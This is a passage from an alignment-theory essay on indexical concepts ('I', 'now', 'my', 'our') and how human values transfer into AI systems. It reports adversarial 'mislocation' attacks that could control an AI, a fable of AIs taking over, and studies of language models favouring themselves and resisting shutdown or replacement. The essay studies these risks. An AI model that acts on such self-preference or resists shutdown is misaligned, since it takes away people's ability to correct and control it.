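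Near-duplicates and fakes are more dangerous than exact duplicates. Mislocation can be accidental, when f and g satisfy the formal conditions but don't correspond to the file in the intended sense. Replacing the question then produces a garbled world, and any answer found there is worthless. Mislocation can also be adversarial. The AI itself, or some distant civilisation, could fill its surroundings with fake questions and answers designed to be as easy as possible to locate. If a fake's location takes 10 fewer bits to describe than the real one's, the fake receives about a million times the weight, other things being equal, since 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. Whoever planted the fake could then choose the answer and so control the AI.

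Leake and Persson include several defences. Among the states where f works, they keep those closest in time to the start of the search, so that later fakes don't count. They also use two large files of observations, one made before the question and the other after it but before anyone starts the AI. The formula has to locate both files and place the question before the later one. Finally, a genuine answer must begin with a long code computed from the question and the answer, because a short answer such as "yes" would otherwise turn up by chance all over the universe.

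These defences again rely on a physical token. Leake and Persson write that they rely on the two observation files being "uniquely identifying enough", so much of the information that ties the formula to this world comes from data that somebody collected in it. This is close to Strawson's answer, but it uses a large file instead of pointing. The files work well against accidental doubles, because a long and varied record of the world is unlikely to occur twice by chance, but they are weaker against an adversary who has read them and can make copies.

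In *Orthogonal*, which announced the organisation of the same name, Leake made QACI its foremost project and expected progress to take "months to years". The formal version filled in most of the mathematics, although it marks some definitions as tentative. It doesn't explain how to build an AI that could make good guesses about such an enormous calculation, and no test of the location method appears to have followed. Leake later described malignancy in the prior as a crux of designing a formal goal. This is the possibility that an adversary could exploit the weights an AI gives to hypotheses before it sees any evidence, which is what makes adversarial mislocation possible.

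## "I", "here" and "now" when observers receive different data

An AI system can fail to share Ana's concept of "me" even if nobody in the village has a double. Observers in different places receive different data, but Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires them to agree on two observables, X₁ and X₂. These observables can be just part of the data Ana and the system receive, and what the theorem guarantees about "me" depends on which part they choose.

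### Footage that both of them watch

Suppose a camera in the village square records all morning (X₁) and all evening (X₂), and Ana and the system both model these recordings. Each day, Ana is either tired all day or rested all day, with probability ½ each. The same is true of Ben, independently of Ana. Tired people walk slowly, so the footage shows who is tired. Ana always wears a green coat and Ben a grey one, and everything else in the footage is noise.

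The natural latent consists of two bits, one for whether Ana is tired and one for whether Ben is tired. The theorem guarantees that Ana and the system can translate it. If Ana wants the woman in the green coat to get some rest, the system has a variable for that woman's tiredness.

Nothing in this latent marks the woman in the green coat as "me". Ana may use "me" as her name for one half of the pair, but isomorphism doesn't preserve names. No natural latent over the footage could contain such a mark. Let V be the viewer. The recordings are the same for every viewer, so X₁ gives no information about V. By redundancy, the latent is a function of X₁, so it gives none either. If redundancy holds only to within ε bits, the latent contains at most ε bits about V.

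Ana would still recognise herself at once. She remembers putting on the green coat, and if the camera is live, she can wave and see the woman wave. But the feeling of her arm moving isn't in the footage, so she is matching the footage against data that only she receives.

Lewis makes a similar point about Rudolf Lingens, Perry's amnesiac in the Stanford library, who reads a biography of himself without realising it's about him. Lingens might eventually conclude from books that exactly one person is in a certain perceptual situation, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, in aisle five on floor six. That solves his problem only because he also knows that he himself is in that situation, which he didn't learn from a book.

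### Streams that each of them receives alone

Ana and the system could instead each model their own sensory stream, with X₁ as what the observer receives in the morning and X₂ as what that observer receives in the evening. This violates the theorem's premise because Ana's X₁ is a pattern of nerve signals and the system's is an array of pixels, so they have no common set of values to assign probabilities to. Both could infer some of the same facts from their streams, such as whether the school bell has rung, and use those facts as observables. But the data would then be shared again, and nothing in it would indicate who is observing.

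We could also treat the two streams as instances of one variable, "what I receive". Suppose an engineer converts both to a common format. Each stream starts with a bit that is 1 if its receiver is low on energy and 0 if not, and the rest is noise with the same distribution for both. The system spends each day on either full power or reserve power, with probability ½ each, however well Ana has slept. The two models then assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. Each model has an exact natural latent, "whether I am low on energy", and the obvious translation pairs Ana's 1 with the system's 1.

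Ana's "I am tired" therefore becomes the system's "I am on reserve power". The translation preserves the role that "I" plays in each model but changes whom it is about, so in Kaplan's terms it matches character but not content. If Ana took the system's answer as a report on herself, she would be right half the time. The example of Mia, her copy and the nurse's charts had the same result, but the two girls were indistinguishable. Here the same result arises between a woman and a computer, because each has correctly applied the rule "model what I receive".

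Lewis discusses an extreme case of this, also borrowed from Perry. A madman called Heimson believes that he is David Hume, and his head may match Hume's in every way relevant to that belief. Lewis holds that the two men believe the same thing, because each ascribes to himself the property of being Hume. But only Hume is right, so even a perfect translation from what is in Hume's head to what is in Heimson's would turn a true belief into a false one.

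### Ana's stream as data for the system

Now suppose Ana wears glasses with a camera and a wristband that measures her pulse, and both devices send their data to the system. For both Ana and the system, X₁ is her morning recording and X₂ is her evening recording. If their models agree about these recordings, the theorem applies. Ana's latent is "whether I am tired" and the system's is "whether the source of this stream is tired", and each gives the correct value of the other every day. The system's own power level is a separate variable, defined over different data.

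The system now represents Ana's perspective from the outside. To Ana, the stream is just how things look, but to the system it is one input among many, from someone else. "The source of this stream" also fits whoever is wearing the devices. If Ben puts them on at noon, a system that relies on this description will attribute his tiredness to Ana. The system needs a record of whose data it is receiving, which someone has to keep up to date.

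The system might be able to work out the source by itself. Glasses rarely film their wearer's face, but whenever their picture swings left, someone in the square must be turning left. A short stretch of matching movements could supply the roughly 9 bits needed to pick out one villager.

| Observables | Does the theorem apply? | What Ana's latent corresponds to in the system's model | What is missing |
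|---|---|---|---|
| Shared footage | Yes | The tiredness of the woman in the green coat | Which person is "me" |
| Each observer's own stream | Only if both count as one variable | The system's own power level | Whom the latent is about |
| Ana's stream, given to both | Yes | The tiredness of the source of the stream | Who the source is, unless a record says so |

Ana and the system can therefore share both the person and the role. Let R(h) be whether h is tired, where h is whoever has the thought "I am tired". With the shared footage, Ana and the system share the values R(Ana) and R(Ben). When each models its own stream, they share the function R. To get from "I am tired" to "Ana is tired", the system also needs to know that h is Ana. This doesn't follow from the theorem, so the system has to know whose stream it is.

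### The two gods

Lewis devised an example in which only this fact is missing. Two gods live in the same world, one on the tallest mountain, where he throws down manna, and the other on the coldest mountain, where he throws down thunderbolts. Both know every truth about their world that doesn't depend on who is considering it, but neither knows which god he is.

Unlike Black's spheres, the gods differ, so a description can pick out each one. Both gods know both descriptions. Each lacks only one bit of information, which god he is, and no impersonal truth contains it. Lewis suggests this may be because each has an equally perfect view of every part of their world. If so, they are like two people who watch the same footage and receive no other data.

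Someone who believes in thisness could object that the gods don't know everything. Perhaps there is a second possible world, with all the same qualities, in which they have traded places, and they don't know which of the two worlds is actual. Lewis replies that knowing this wouldn't help. A god who knows he is in the first world still doesn't know which of its mountains he is on. If he says "I am on the tallest mountain", he doesn't know which proposition his sentence expresses, so he can't tell whether it is true.

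The example also applies to desires. The gods see that their world is very good, and they want exactly that world to be actual, but neither cares which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god who throws down manna, he would gain a desire. The list of facts he wanted would stay the same, though, because he already wanted every truth about the world to hold.

### "Here" and "now"

Times and places raise the same problem. Lewis describes an insomniac who lies awake through the night of 13–14 February 1978. He knows the date, where he is and how the whole night will go, but he wonders what time it is. If he is awake for eight hours, it would take about 9 bits to tell him which minute it is, and a complete record of the night wouldn't contain that information. Lewis concludes that the one who wonders is a momentary stage of the man, such as the stage at 3:49 a.m., which can't tell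 which of the stages it is.

Suppose Ana writes at three o'clock that Mia needs her medicine now, and the system reads the message at five. A translation that preserves the role of "now" as the reader's present time makes the medicine due at five, while one that preserves the time Ana meant makes it due at three, so it is already two hours late. The system can tell which time Ana meant if the message has a timestamp. If she asks for the medicine "here", the system needs her location, since its own computers may be in another country.

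"Now" has the added difficulty that its value changes during the day, while "I" refers to Ana all day and "here" refers to her house as long as she stays home. Redundancy requires every observable to reveal the same value, so "what time it is now" can't be a natural latent over data from both morning and evening. It can be one over data from a single moment, such as the readings of two clocks in Ana's kitchen.

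### Hypotheses that connect a stream to a world

Several researchers have tried to give an artificial agent a formal way to work out where its own data stream comes from. One proposal adds bridge hypotheses to the agent's model of the world. These state how things in the world correspond to the agent's experiences. Rob Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* illustrates the idea with an imaginary agent called Cai, which receives colours in groups of four, such as cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta.

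Cai supposes that the world is a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles and that Cai itself is the tile in the middle. The four colours then show the four neighbouring tiles. Two hypotheses both fit everything Cai has seen so far:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| **Bridge** | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan |
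| **Physics** | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, with several further rules and exceptions | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades |

Hypothesis A has the simpler bridge and hypothesis B has the simpler physics, and they predict different colours in future. The agent therefore has to weigh the complexity of the bridge against the complexity of the physics. If it penalizes complicated bridges too little, it could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some part of its experience. If it penalizes them too much, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states.

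For Ana and the system, a bridge would state whose stream it describes and how to get from the state of the village to the stream's contents. The system could hold one bridge for its own cameras and another for Ana's glasses. But *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* warns that drawing a permanent line between physical and bridge hypotheses is risky, because designers might penalise the complexity of one kind too heavily. A set of bridges that worked for one kind of brain might also fail to predict what new hardware would add to that brain's experience.

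Bridges also need to allow for the stream to change or stop. *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) criticises a standard model in which an agent and its environment are two machines that interact only by exchanging symbols. An agent limited to this model cannot represent the possibility that a pill alters its memory or a falling anvil destroys it. With suitable bridges, it could recognise that its perceptions depend on a particular sensor, and so protect it. A commenter replied that people start out with a similar separation between mind and world but still learn that drugs and injuries affect thought, so a capable agent might learn the same. Bensinger doubted that such a fix would be general enough, and left even the formalisation of bridge hypotheses as an open problem.

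### The cost of a location

The AI theorist Marcus Hutter offers a way to weigh a world model against its bridge. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that a theory of the universe is incomplete until it also locates the observer. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) describes this second part as the way to extract our subjective experience from the computed universe. The best complete theory is the one that minimises

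length(theory of the universe) + length(observer localization)

Hutter shows why the second term matters by writing the whole numbers one after another in binary: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A very short program can generate the resulting string, which contains every finite pattern, including a complete description of our universe. But this theory can't make predictions without the location of our universe in the string, and specifying that location takes about as many bits as describing the universe directly, so the theory saves nothing overall.

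The same trade-off occurs on smaller scales. A young child who thinks of itself as the centre of the world is always at position (0, 0, 0). When people adopt a common map, each of them has to add their own position on it, which takes about 33 bits, enough to single out one person. Similarly, it takes 3 bits to say which of the eight planets is ours. The extra bits are worthwhile when the common map is much simpler than separate maps would be.

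Ana and the system could therefore have the same theory of the village and differ only in their localizations. To translate Ana's "me", the system would use her localization, which is again the fact that the stream is hers, instead of its own.

However, as with Black's spheres, the result can depend on the coding. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes that changing the programming language alters program lengths by at most a constant, which matters little over a long stream of data. But the two gods differ by one bit, so changing the language could reverse which god is easier to locate.

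### Agents that belong to the world they predict

A localization can extract an observer's data from the world, but the observer's actions must fit into the world too. AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, combines planning with Solomonoff's method of prediction. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't in the game. AIXI also can't be part of any world it considers. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes, programs can approximate AIXI's mixture of possible environments from below, but they can't approximate AIXI itself this way.

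Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, joint AIXI, that predicts its own actions and its observations by the same rules. They test it on a simple environment that repeats each action back to the agent. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to all the repetitions falls towards zero, so it fails to learn the environment. But an adversary would have to choose those sequences, and nobody knows whether the agent itself would ever produce them. Wyeth and Hutter also show that a standard correction to the probabilities lets the model learn any deterministic environment.

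They think more highly of reflective AIXI, which gives the agent and its environments access to the same idealised oracle. This agent can reason about itself, although it still needs unlimited computing power.

### Finding oneself by one's source code

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, try to do without bridges. They argue that an agent that has to learn a bridge will at first find it about as plausible that it is a random clump of dust in space as that it is a robot. It may also be very unsure what will happen if someone throws a towel over its camera. "All the pixels are black" is a simple condition to state about the stream, though extremely complicated to state in terms of atoms, so a hypothesis on which physics changes when the pixels go black is only slightly more complex than one on which it doesn't.

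Their agent instead has beliefs about the physical world and about what various programs output. An operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the world is running. Roughly, the world is running a program if its physical state would reveal the program's output. Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1. These two distributions overlap by 0.2 (on) + 0.1 (off) = 0.3, so the probability that the world isn't running the program is at most 0.3.

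The agent locates itself by applying this operation to its own source code. It exists wherever the world runs that code, and its experiences are the inputs the world runs the code on. Its values can also refer to the code. Kosoy and Appel contrast "maximizing my own happiness", which depends on the agent's code, with "maximizing Alice's happiness", which doesn't.

The approach helps with translation because the values concern which computations take place, rather than what an agent receives or does, so Ana and an AI system with different senses could in principle have the same values. But the agent must have access to its own source code, and nobody has Ana's. The agent must also care about computations rather than physical things as such.

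Source code is also a role that several individuals can fill, since two copies of the agent would have the same code. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that the theory might need an addition to predict which of several copies "I" will experience. They are more troubled that, under the theory, running more computations can never make an outcome worse. Many people would rank a world full of misery below one in which everything that matters has been destroyed, but the agent can't. Kosoy and Appel have proved basic properties of the bridge transform, but not yet that their agent learns faster than one with bridges.

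### What an assistant needs

On a deflationary view, an assistant needs none of this to serve Ana. When she is tired, she wants it to know that Ana is tired, not to think "I am tired" itself. It can represent that fact in the third person.

Lewis's remarks about maps support this view. A map that lacks the dot marking its own location doesn't misrepresent anything, whereas leaving off the railways would distort the countryside. Torre adds in *De Se Knowledge and the Possibility of an Omniscient Being* that Lewis's theory allows two senses in which someone else can know what I know about myself, one of which is compatible with an omniscient being. The system could share Ana's state of mind, or it could know of Ana what she knows of herself, and only the second seems useful to her.

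The deflationary view seems right about Ana's perspective, provided the system knows which person and time her words refer to. The system can then treat her wishes as ordinary facts about what Ana wants at that time. A login, a timestamp or the sound of her voice will usually be enough, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will have any of these.

But the system may also need to locate itself in order to act. Suppose two identical delivery robots have the same complete map of the village, which shows one robot at the pharmacy and the other at the school. Ana asks for the robot at the pharmacy to bring her medicine. Both robots represent her wish correctly, but like Lewis's gods, neither knows which one it is. Either could find out by turning its wheels and seeing which robot moves on the map.

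The sceptics about "I" might say that a robot needs only the right wiring between its map and its wheels, not a thought about itself. Either way, something has to connect one of the two robots on the map to this robot's wheels, and Ana's location on the map can't do that.

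## What "my" and "our" mean once a value is copied into another agent

An assistant can act on Ana's wishes without having those wishes itself. A more ambitious plan is to copy human values into the AI system so that it wants what people want. Even a word-for-word copy can go wrong, because a value that contains "my" or "our" may be about someone else once a different agent holds it.

### Three ways to store one value

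Suppose an engineer copies Ana's wish that "my children should flourish". Ana has one child, Mia, so on the day of copying there are three equally accurate ways to store whom the wish concerns:

- a fixed list, {Mia}
- a role, "Ana's children"
- the unresolved indexical, "my children"

They stop matching as soon as something changes. Each row of the table shows one change. The second child is called Tom, and in the swap Ana gave birth to Zoe but brought up Mia.

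| Change | {Mia} | "Ana's children" | "My children" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has a second child | Mia | Mia and Tom | Mia and Tom, if Ana holds the value |
| Ana learns of the swap | Mia | Zoe if birth decides, Mia if upbringing does | The same as the role, if Ana holds the value |
| The engineer installs the value in Ben | Mia | Mia | Zoe |
| The engineer installs the value in the AI system | Mia | Mia | Nobody, or whatever the system counts as its children |

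With the list, the system would treat Tom like any other child in the village. The role includes him, but the system could satisfy it by changing who fits the role. If Mia fell ill and another family adopted her, all of Ana's legal children might be flourishing even though nobody had helped Mia. Ana's own value seems to combine the list and the role. New children join the list because of their relation to her, but Mia never leaves it, and after the swap Ana might want both girls on it.

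As long as only Ana holds the value, the role and the indexical pick out the same children, so we can't tell by watching her which form to copy. The choice matters only when another agent holds the value.

### Where selfish values come from

"My" depends on "me", and it isn't obvious how a brain comes to have a value about "me". Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, raises this puzzle in *Where do selfish values come from?* Each human seems to care more about themselves than about others. But nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves, so selfishness can't start out as concern for whoever fits one.

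Dai considers three designs for a selfish agent:

- **Perceptions:** its utility depends on what it perceives, as in AIXI.
- **Built-in description:** its utility depends on the state of the world, and its designer includes a detailed description of the agent from the start.
- **Updating:** its utility depends on the state of the world but changes with experience. The agent starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one.

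The built-in description doesn't fit humans, for the reason just given. The other two designs are not reflectively consistent, meaning an agent with either design would choose to redesign itself. Dai's example is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for £100. On heads, it gives the agent £10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being an agent that would pay has an expected value of ½ × £10,000 − ½ × £100 = £4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, an agent gains nothing by paying if it cares only about its own future perceptions, or if it has stopped caring about versions of itself that saw heads.

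A commenter doubted that this problem has a right answer, so Dai offered a simpler one. An egoist is about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. If the egoist expects to become each copy with probability ½, it expects ½ × 1 = 0.5 units from a selfish choice and ½ × 2 = 1 unit from a generous one, so it hopes that the chooser will be generous. But the chooser gets one unit by being selfish and nothing by being generous, so an egoistic chooser will be selfish.

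Each of the three designs gives "me" a different meaning after the copying.

| Design | Who counts as "me" | What the chooser does |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptions | The chooser | Takes one unit |
| Built-in description | Both copies, if both fit the description | Gives two units |
| Updating | Anyone who has made the same observations | Takes one unit, because only the chooser has seen the offer |

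The built-in description gives the result the egoist wanted in advance, but only because it no longer distinguishes between the copies. An agent with this design would care just as much about a distant double who fitted the description.

Dai thinks people may begin with one of the other designs and later fix a description of themselves in place. But a person might decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and try to undo the changes. Someone who restored the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't know which course is right and suspects that selfishness raises as many philosophical problems as altruism.

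Some commenters thought selfishness was easy to explain. One pointed out that people feel only the pleasures and pains of their own nervous systems, but Dai replied that this is the perceptions design, which has the problems already described. Another said that if a population of agents starts with random preferences, most of those left after a few generations will be ones that work for their own survival. Dai agreed that evolution could have made people selfish, but he was asking how that selfishness works as a way of making decisions. A third suggested that infants first learn what a person is, then learn concern for themselves and others at different rates, depending on how strongly they catch other people's emotions. This could explain how selfish people are, but not what "me" refers to when there are two copies.

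### A pointer that depends on where it is stored

Vladimir Nesov answered the puzzle about birth more directly. He argued that a brain can point to its owner, so it doesn't need a description of them. He compared this to a file offset, a number in a computer's memory that gives the position of some data without describing it. If someone copies the number to another computer with different files, it leads to different data, but if they move the whole computer to another room, it still leads to the same data. Similarly, a value about "me" concerns a particular person, with all their details, because that person's brain contains it.

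This explains well how a newborn could have a value about itself. It also explains why "my children" changes from Mia to Zoe when the value is copied into Ben, since the engineer copied the offset but not the files. But it doesn't remove the conflict between the egoist's copies, because when a whole computer is duplicated, the offset on each computer leads to that computer's own files.

Some uses of "my" still refer to the same thing after copying. If a machine copied Ana, "I should be healthy" would be about a different woman in each copy, but "my daughter" would refer to the same girl, Mia, because both women would have the same five years of memories of her. The two women might compete for a single dose of medicine for themselves, but both would give it to Mia if she needed it. They would still disagree about whose house Mia should live in.

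The surroundings can change too. *Questioning Computationalism* reports Sahil's argument that a simulated person's thoughts about temperature concern the simulated temperature, so they no longer have the connection to a physical body needed to look after that body. Nesov's comparison supports this for words like "here" and "this room", but names are less clear. If a simulated Ana lived with a simulated Mia, her first thoughts about "Mia" would come from memories of the girl in the village, so on Kripke's account they would be about that girl. After Ana had spent years with the simulated girl, the name might come to refer to the simulated girl instead, much as "Madagascar" came to name the island.

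### Three readings of concern for humans

Phil Goetz applies the same distinctions to humanity as a whole. He imagines an AI that uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they behave. The AI can easily see that humans care about human suffering, but it could interpret this concern in three ways.

| Reading | What humans care about | What an AI with the same value would care about, according to Goetz |
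|---|---|---|
| De re | Humans in particular | Humans |
| De dicto | Whatever meets a certain standard | Anything that meets the standard |
| De se | The valuer's own kind | AIs |

Goetz wrote the argument to accompany a fable in which people justify their privileges by a general standard. The AIs in the fable meet that standard better than people do and therefore conclude that they should take over as custodians of life on Earth.

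Goetz considers the de re reading implausible because humans, of all the species on Earth, would have had to pick out their own by chance. The de dicto reading also requires some luck, because humans would have to come out best on many different standards, although this is less surprising if the standards are correlated. The de se reading involves no coincidence, and he thinks evolutionary theory requires that reading. He concludes that the de re reading, which would protect humans, is probably false, that the de dicto reading is unstable, and that the de se reading means immediate takeover by AI.

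The coincidence argument confuses why someone has a value with what the value is about. Ana cares more about Mia than about any of the other four billion or so girls and women. This is no coincidence, since Ana is Mia's mother and brought her up, but it doesn't follow that she cares about Mia only as "whoever is my daughter". Similarly, being human could explain why people came to care about humans, even if that value is now about humans in particular.

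To separate the readings, we would have to ask about cases where their implications differ. For example, suppose someone learns that they will permanently turn into an octopus tomorrow. If they want humans to flourish after that, even at some cost to octopuses, their concern is not simply for whatever kind they belong to.

The appeal to evolution is also weaker than it looks. Natural selection favours genes that help copies of themselves, so it predicts concern for oneself and close relatives much more directly than concern for a whole species. People also care about dogs and forests, which a single value about "our kind" wouldn't explain.

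Even if the de se reading is correct, Goetz's consequence doesn't follow from it alone. An AI that learns this reading has learned that each human cares about that human's own kind. It will care about AIs for the same reason only if its designers install the value with "our" unresolved. A commenter made a similar point about a system that watches someone try to get a cookie. It would normally learn that this person wants the cookie, and making it want the cookie for itself would take extra work.

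*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already addressed this problem. A robot can learn from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" The paper's solution is to give the robot the fixed objective of maximising reward for the human. This objective refers to the person by role, an option that Goetz's three readings leave out.

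Goetz replied to the commenter that, to help sensibly, the system has to know not just who wants the cookie but also why they want it, how hungry they are and how healthy the cookie is. The strongest part of his argument is that engineers would produce a "shallow copy" of human values if they replaced every "us" in them with a pointer to humans. The original values share a justification, that they are good for us, so a person who rethinks one may rethink others. The copied values lose that justification, and Goetz fears the AI would hold them as rigidly as a fanatic.

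The list {Mia} has the same problem on a small scale, since it contains no reason to add Tom. A list of all living humans would likewise contain no basis for deciding whether to add a simulated person. But the system could also store the justification for the list, which is the fact that the people it serves care about these beings as members of their own kind. It could then extend the list as they would, without counting itself as a member. Goetz leaves open whether pointers to humans could ever be made to work like the original values. He suggests that perhaps no AI can really have human values unless people accept it as human.

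There is some evidence that AI models can favour AIs. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had language models compare different quantities of goods, including lives and the wellbeing of individuals. It fitted a logarithmic curve of utility against quantity for each good, then used the curves to calculate how much of one good a model would exchange for another. One model valued the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. The de se reading predicts this, but the model also valued the populations of some countries above others, which a preference for AIs wouldn't explain, so training can evidently produce unwanted rankings in other ways.

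A more direct test would hold the value constant and change who benefits from it. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) could help with this because it labels the values in its dilemmas by whom they affect. In a dilemma where an AI is monitoring another AI that may be deceiving people, it labels "compassionate care" as affecting humans and "AI safety assurance" as affecting an AI. If a model consistently gave more weight to the same value when an AI benefited, that would be better evidence for the de se reading than a single exchange rate.

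### Who belongs to "we"

Goetz's de se reading also assumes that an AI's "own kind" would be AIs, but the rule for "we" requires only that the group include the speaker. When Ana says "Our children should be safe", she could mean her family's children, the village's or everyone's. In a village of 500 people, specifying which group she means could in principle take 499 bits, one for each other villager. Context usually narrows the choice to a few groups, but it may not settle whether "we" includes the listener, especially if the listener is an AI.

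A system can store "Our village should thrive" in the same three forms as Ana's wish about her children. A list of residents soon goes out of date. The role "the village where Ana lives" refers to a different village if Ana moves, even if she still cares about her old neighbours. If the system keeps the phrase "our village" without specifying whose village it is, the phrase might refer to wherever the system's computers are.

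An AI could take "we" to mean AIs, all minds that learned from human writing, or Ana's village and itself. In either of the last two cases, even a de se copy of human values would include concern for humans. Experiments suggest that language models can draw the boundary of "we" very differently depending on what people tell them.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two names beside each. Without information about which model it was, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Claude in 51% of its answers, about chance. The figure rose to 91% when the researchers told it it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.4% when they told it it was Claude. Models also favoured a fictional model called Kingo when told they were Kingo.

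The preference extended from "me" to something like "us". GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of its answers when told it was ChatGPT, and in 10% when told it was the competing model. The preference also affected its hiring advice. On a seven-point scale, GPT-4o rated a job candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 and one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it rated them 5.05 and 5.12.

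In another test, models with no assigned identity favoured words such as "me" over words such as "them". This resembles Nesov's offset, because the preference existed before anything in the conversation established whom "me" referred to. Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were not just playing a role, since telling them to be neutral made little difference. But a model could stay in character despite that instruction, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Either way, one line of text determined whom the preference favoured.

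Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, changed what "I" refers to in five open-weight models. They trained the models on short dialogues stating that the model is its weights (its trained parameters), its model family, its goal, its preferences or its currently running process. The dialogues also stated when that thing ends, but expressed no desires or value judgements. Hao and Ho then asked whether an identical copy would be the model itself, and whether the model approved of being shut down and replaced.

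| What "I" refers to | "The copy is me" | Approves replacement by an identical copy | Approves replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The models that identified with a running process resemble Dai's chooser who takes one unit, because a copy's survival is no substitute for their own. Those that identified with their goal or preferences are closer to the agent with a built-in description. When the models in the model-family row denied that the copy was "me", they typically said that both belonged to the same lineage, so a copy can be part of "us" without being "me".

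The boundary also affected which more capable successor the models chose. Before this training, in 96% of answers they chose a successor that would follow the human operator, and in 4% they chose one that would continue themselves. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose a continuation of themselves in 43–48% of answers.

These are answers to multiple-choice questions, so they don't show what the models would do if they had the power to act, and they don't test Sahil's prediction that language models will be too "stuck in simulation" to defend themselves very willfully. But the results show that "we should survive" can change meaning even when the wording stays the same. Hao and Ho add that developers can't avoid the issue by leaving the boundary unspecified, because ordinary training will produce one anyway.

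### Knowing a value and having it

Jessica Taylor uses hunger as an example of an indexical value. Alice's drive to eat concerns her own stomach, and Bob doesn't naturally want food in Alice's stomach. Taylor finds this unsurprising, since Alice's nerves connect her brain to her own digestive system and not to Bob's. She argues that even "human values" is indexical in effect, because if octopuses had invented computers first, their researchers would be trying to align AI with octopus values.

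Bob can know that Alice is hungry and still not care. If he does want to help, he has to act on her value differently than she does, by giving her food instead of eating it himself. An AI system could likewise know whose stomach Alice means by "mine" and predict exactly when she will eat, but give her hunger no weight in its decisions. Its helpfulness wouldn't prove that it cared about her hunger, since, as Taylor points out, agents with many different goals would comply with people's requests as long as their survival depended on it.

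She compares the conversion to the theory of relativity, which translates positions and velocities from one observer's point of view to another's. She thinks a "semantic theory of relativity" for values would be hard to work out. Translating hunger is fairly simple, because it only requires making Alice the holder in U(world, holder). Taste is harder because what Alice finds beautiful depends on the details of her mind, so the system would need to model much of that mind as well as know who she is. Taylor notes that enhancing human abilities would require less of this translation, because the enhanced people would pursue their own values directly.

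Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning separates knowing a value from having it. The human and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on a number θ that only the human knows. The robot's beliefs about θ are its knowledge of the value. It has the value because its designers make its reward equal to the human's.

In an example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making p paperclips and q staples earns a reward of θp + (1 − θ)q. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If its average estimate of θ is m, these options are worth 90m, 90(1 − m) and 50, so it should make only paperclips if m is above 5/9, only staples if m is below 4/9, and 50 of each if m is in between. The robot never has to want paperclips for itself, but the reward counts the paperclips the human owns, so the example's designers had decided whose paperclips "my paperclips" refers to before the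 robot learned anything.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) extends this kind of game from around ten possible goals to about 10⁴⁰⁰. Singling out one goal takes about 1,300 bits, but those bits don't identify whose goal it is, because the game's definition already specifies which player is the human.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, θ also stays fixed. But people change their minds, and when they do, it matters which attitude the system has. Suppose Ana wants Mia to win the singing contest but changes her mind when she sees how unhappy the rehearsals make Mia.

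| What the system has | What it does after Ana changes her mind |
|---|---|
| Knowledge that Ana wants Mia to win | Corrects its records |
| A desire that Mia win | Keeps trying to make Mia win |
| A desire that Ana get what she wants | Stops trying to make Mia win |

In the discussion of Dai's puzzle, a commenter distinguished adopting an estimate of someone's values from adopting a pointer to those values. The difference shows when the agent finds that its estimate was wrong. An agent with a pointer corrects the estimate, as the system in the last row does.

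But a pointer to Ana's wishes has a loophole like the one in the role "Ana's children". The system could satisfy the pointer by changing what Ana wants. A desire about Mia herself doesn't have this loophole. Ana might therefore want the system to follow her changing wishes about singing contests, but to keep Mia safe even if someone persuaded Ana to stop caring about her.

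## How trained language models represent individuals and speakers

The AI system that Ana asks to keep Mia safe would today most likely run on a language model, a neural network that learned to predict text. Experiments on these models bear on three separate questions about her request:

- Can the model work out which girl Ana means?
- Does some variable inside the model correspond to Ana's concept of Mia?
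- Does that variable satisfy mediation and redundancy, so that the natural latents theorem guarantees the correspondence?

A filing system can retrieve Mia's record by name without containing any concept of her. Two minds could also have matching concepts of Mia by luck, without meeting the theorem's conditions.

### Do separately trained networks agree?

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that separately trained networks come to represent data in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used each network to turn a set of items into lists of numbers, then found each item's nearest neighbours among the others. They measured how similar two networks' representations were by how many of these neighbours matched. Among 78 vision models tested on photographs of places, the more competent models had representations more similar to one another.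 On Wikipedia images and their captions, better language models also had representations more similar to those of vision models.

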